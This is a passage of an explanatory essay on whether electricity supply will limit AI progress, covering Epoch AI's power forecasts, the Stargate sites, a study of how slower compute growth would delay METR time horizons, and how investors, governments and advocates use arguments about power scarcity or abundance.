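AI's power supply has grown faster than some of these forecasts implied. Epoch AI's 2024 study projected that American AI capacity would grow by 47% a year from 3 gigawatts, reaching 6.5 gigawatts after two years. By the end of 2025, AI capacity worldwide was about 30 gigawatts, while Dean had expected 15. If half of the 30 gigawatts was in the United States, a share Epoch AI has used elsewhere, American capacity was more than twice what the 2024 study projected, though the study and the worldwide estimate count cooling and other equipment differently.

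Aschenbrenner was closer, predicting that the largest cluster would need about a gigawatt in 2026. The largest AI sites have now reached roughly that size. If their power continued to double every ten months, as it has since mid-2024, the largest would pass 10 gigawatts in mid-2029 and 100 in early 2032, one to two years later than he forecast.

Epoch AI has revised its forecasts several times. In April 2025 it projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Later, in a paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, it estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power to limit training before anything else did, but in its December 2025 article it played down the power bottleneck.

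Large planned data centres have still taken time to build. The 2024 study cited reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a campus called Stargate that could grow to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Stargate has since become a group of sites. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that 0.3 gigawatts were operating in Abilene, Texas, and that six more American sites were under construction. It projected a total of more than 9 gigawatts by 2029.

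The growth of power for AI will probably slow within a few years. If the world's AI capacity kept doubling every year from 30 gigawatts, it would reach 960 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about three-quarters of all American generating capacity. A high projection by the research organisation RAND, quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), puts the power needs of AI data centres at up to 327 gigawatts in 2030, which would require capacity to grow by only 61% a year. The effect of a slowdown on AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from compute.

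### What slower growth in compute would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI systems' time horizon. The testing organisation METR defines the time horizon as the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

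Whitfill and his colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute too. For continuous growth rates, their result is

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ measures how much longer the tasks become when effective training compute increases. The exponents λ and β have much the same role as in the software loop equation, but they apply to compute for experiments instead of research labour. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, its continuous growth rate halves, and so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

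They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI systems would then succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend suggested. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for more demanding goals because more of the progress towards them would come after the slowdown begins. Time horizons have recently grown faster than the trend of doubling every seven months, so the forecast dates may be too late.

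Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and one common rate accounted for 91% of the variation. The gains flattened slightly for the largest models. If that flattening is real and continues, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

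This test supports the claim that more training compute helps, but it does not show that algorithms would improve more slowly if developers could run fewer experiments. The predicted delay depends heavily on that assumption. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year even with fewer experiments, roughly the pace Whitfill and colleagues estimate, cutting the growth of compute from fourfold to twofold a year would slow the time horizon's growth by about a quarter instead of half.

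They acknowledge that their main model assumes there is no self-sustaining software loop. Its results therefore cannot be evidence against one. They also tried including human researchers, whose work could continue during a compute slowdown, but this made little difference. Halving compute growth then reduced the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%.

A simpler example shows how much the software assumption matters. Suppose AI that can do all AI research needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Power for AI doubles every year and chips become 1.4 times as efficient, so computing grows 2.8-fold. The time required is

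t = ln(1,000) / (ln(yearly growth of computing) + ln(yearly growth of software efficiency))

| How software improves | Power doubles every year | Power doubles every two years | Power stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, regardless of compute | 2.1 years | 2.3 years (3 months later) | 2.6 years (7 months later) |
| Threefold a year, regardless of compute | 3.2 years | 3.9 years (8 months later) | 4.8 years (19 months later) |
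| Threefold a year now, slowing in proportion to compute growth | 3.2 years | 4.9 years (20 months later) | 9.9 years (6.7 years later) |

A complete halt to growth in power delays the goal by seven months in the top row and nearly seven years in the bottom row. Two forecasters who agree about the power supply could therefore still disagree that widely about the delay. The bottom row most favours the sceptic because in it a shortage of electricity slows the search for better algorithms as well as the training of large models. If AI could instead keep improving its own software on existing chips, the delay might be shorter than in the top row.

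### How people use the argument

Forecasters who expect limits on electricity to slow AI generally predict later dates, which can make safety research and regulation seem less urgent. The table gives a reason for caution, because a government that expects a slow grid to give it seven more years might get only seven more months.

Countries that build power stations quickly also matter to this argument. China connected 429 gigawatts of new capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by Delaware Valley Journal, an American regional news site. Wind and solar made up 83% of it. If those wind and solar farms produce a fifth of their rated power on average, they supply about 71 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. But electricity is a much smaller advantage to a country without enough chips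 to use it. Dean expected China to have only about 12% of the world's AI computing in 2027, partly because American export controls restrict its access to chips.

Brazil and the Gulf states have attracted similar interest. IFP, a think tank in Washington, cites a proposal for a 5-gigawatt campus in Brazil to serve demand that the United States could not meet. It also cites Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42. Aschenbrenner feared that dictatorships in the Middle East could seize the data centres or steal the AI systems inside them. He used the power shortage to argue that America should relax its permit rules and climate commitments. Iran's 2026 attacks on Gulf data centres have since added to the case against building there.

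The same shortage is an opportunity for investors. *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America*, by the infrastructure investment firm Stonepeak, promotes utilities as businesses that already have the grid connections others are waiting for. Aschenbrenner, who has founded an investment firm focused on AI, ended his chapter by hinting that the market had not fully priced in the AI boom.

Suppliers of on-site generators also benefit when grid connections are slow. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, predict that by 2028 more than half of each year's new data centres will have their own power supply. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site power. Both articles come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells industry data and so profits from interest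 in the subject, whichever side is right. The orders are better evidence than a forecast, but manufacturers still have to deliver the equipment.

Warnings of scarcity can help gas producers too. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* claims that AI will require much more natural gas and 75 to 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity, to supply up to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. Even 100 gigawatts running continuously would generate only 876 terawatt-hours a year, so existing plants would have to supply the rest. The centre's director, Mark Mills, made the failed forecast about computers and coal in 1999. That record is a reason to check his figures, though AI's electricity use is growing much faster than the internet's was then.

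Other people gain from saying that power is plentiful. AI companies and chip makers need investors to believe that new data centres will have enough power to run. People who oppose new power stations can cite the Duke University research on spare grid capacity, described in the Council on Foreign Relations article *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*. A developer may have reason to stress scarcity to officials who issue permits and abundance to investors. Anthropic, for example, told American policymakers that the country's AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and that supplying it would be a significant challenge.

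Forecasts can also affect the supply they predict. A new turbine or transformer factory needs 10 to 30 years of demand, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. If manufacturers doubt the AI forecasts and build too few factories, AI could run short of power even if the demand forecasts were right.
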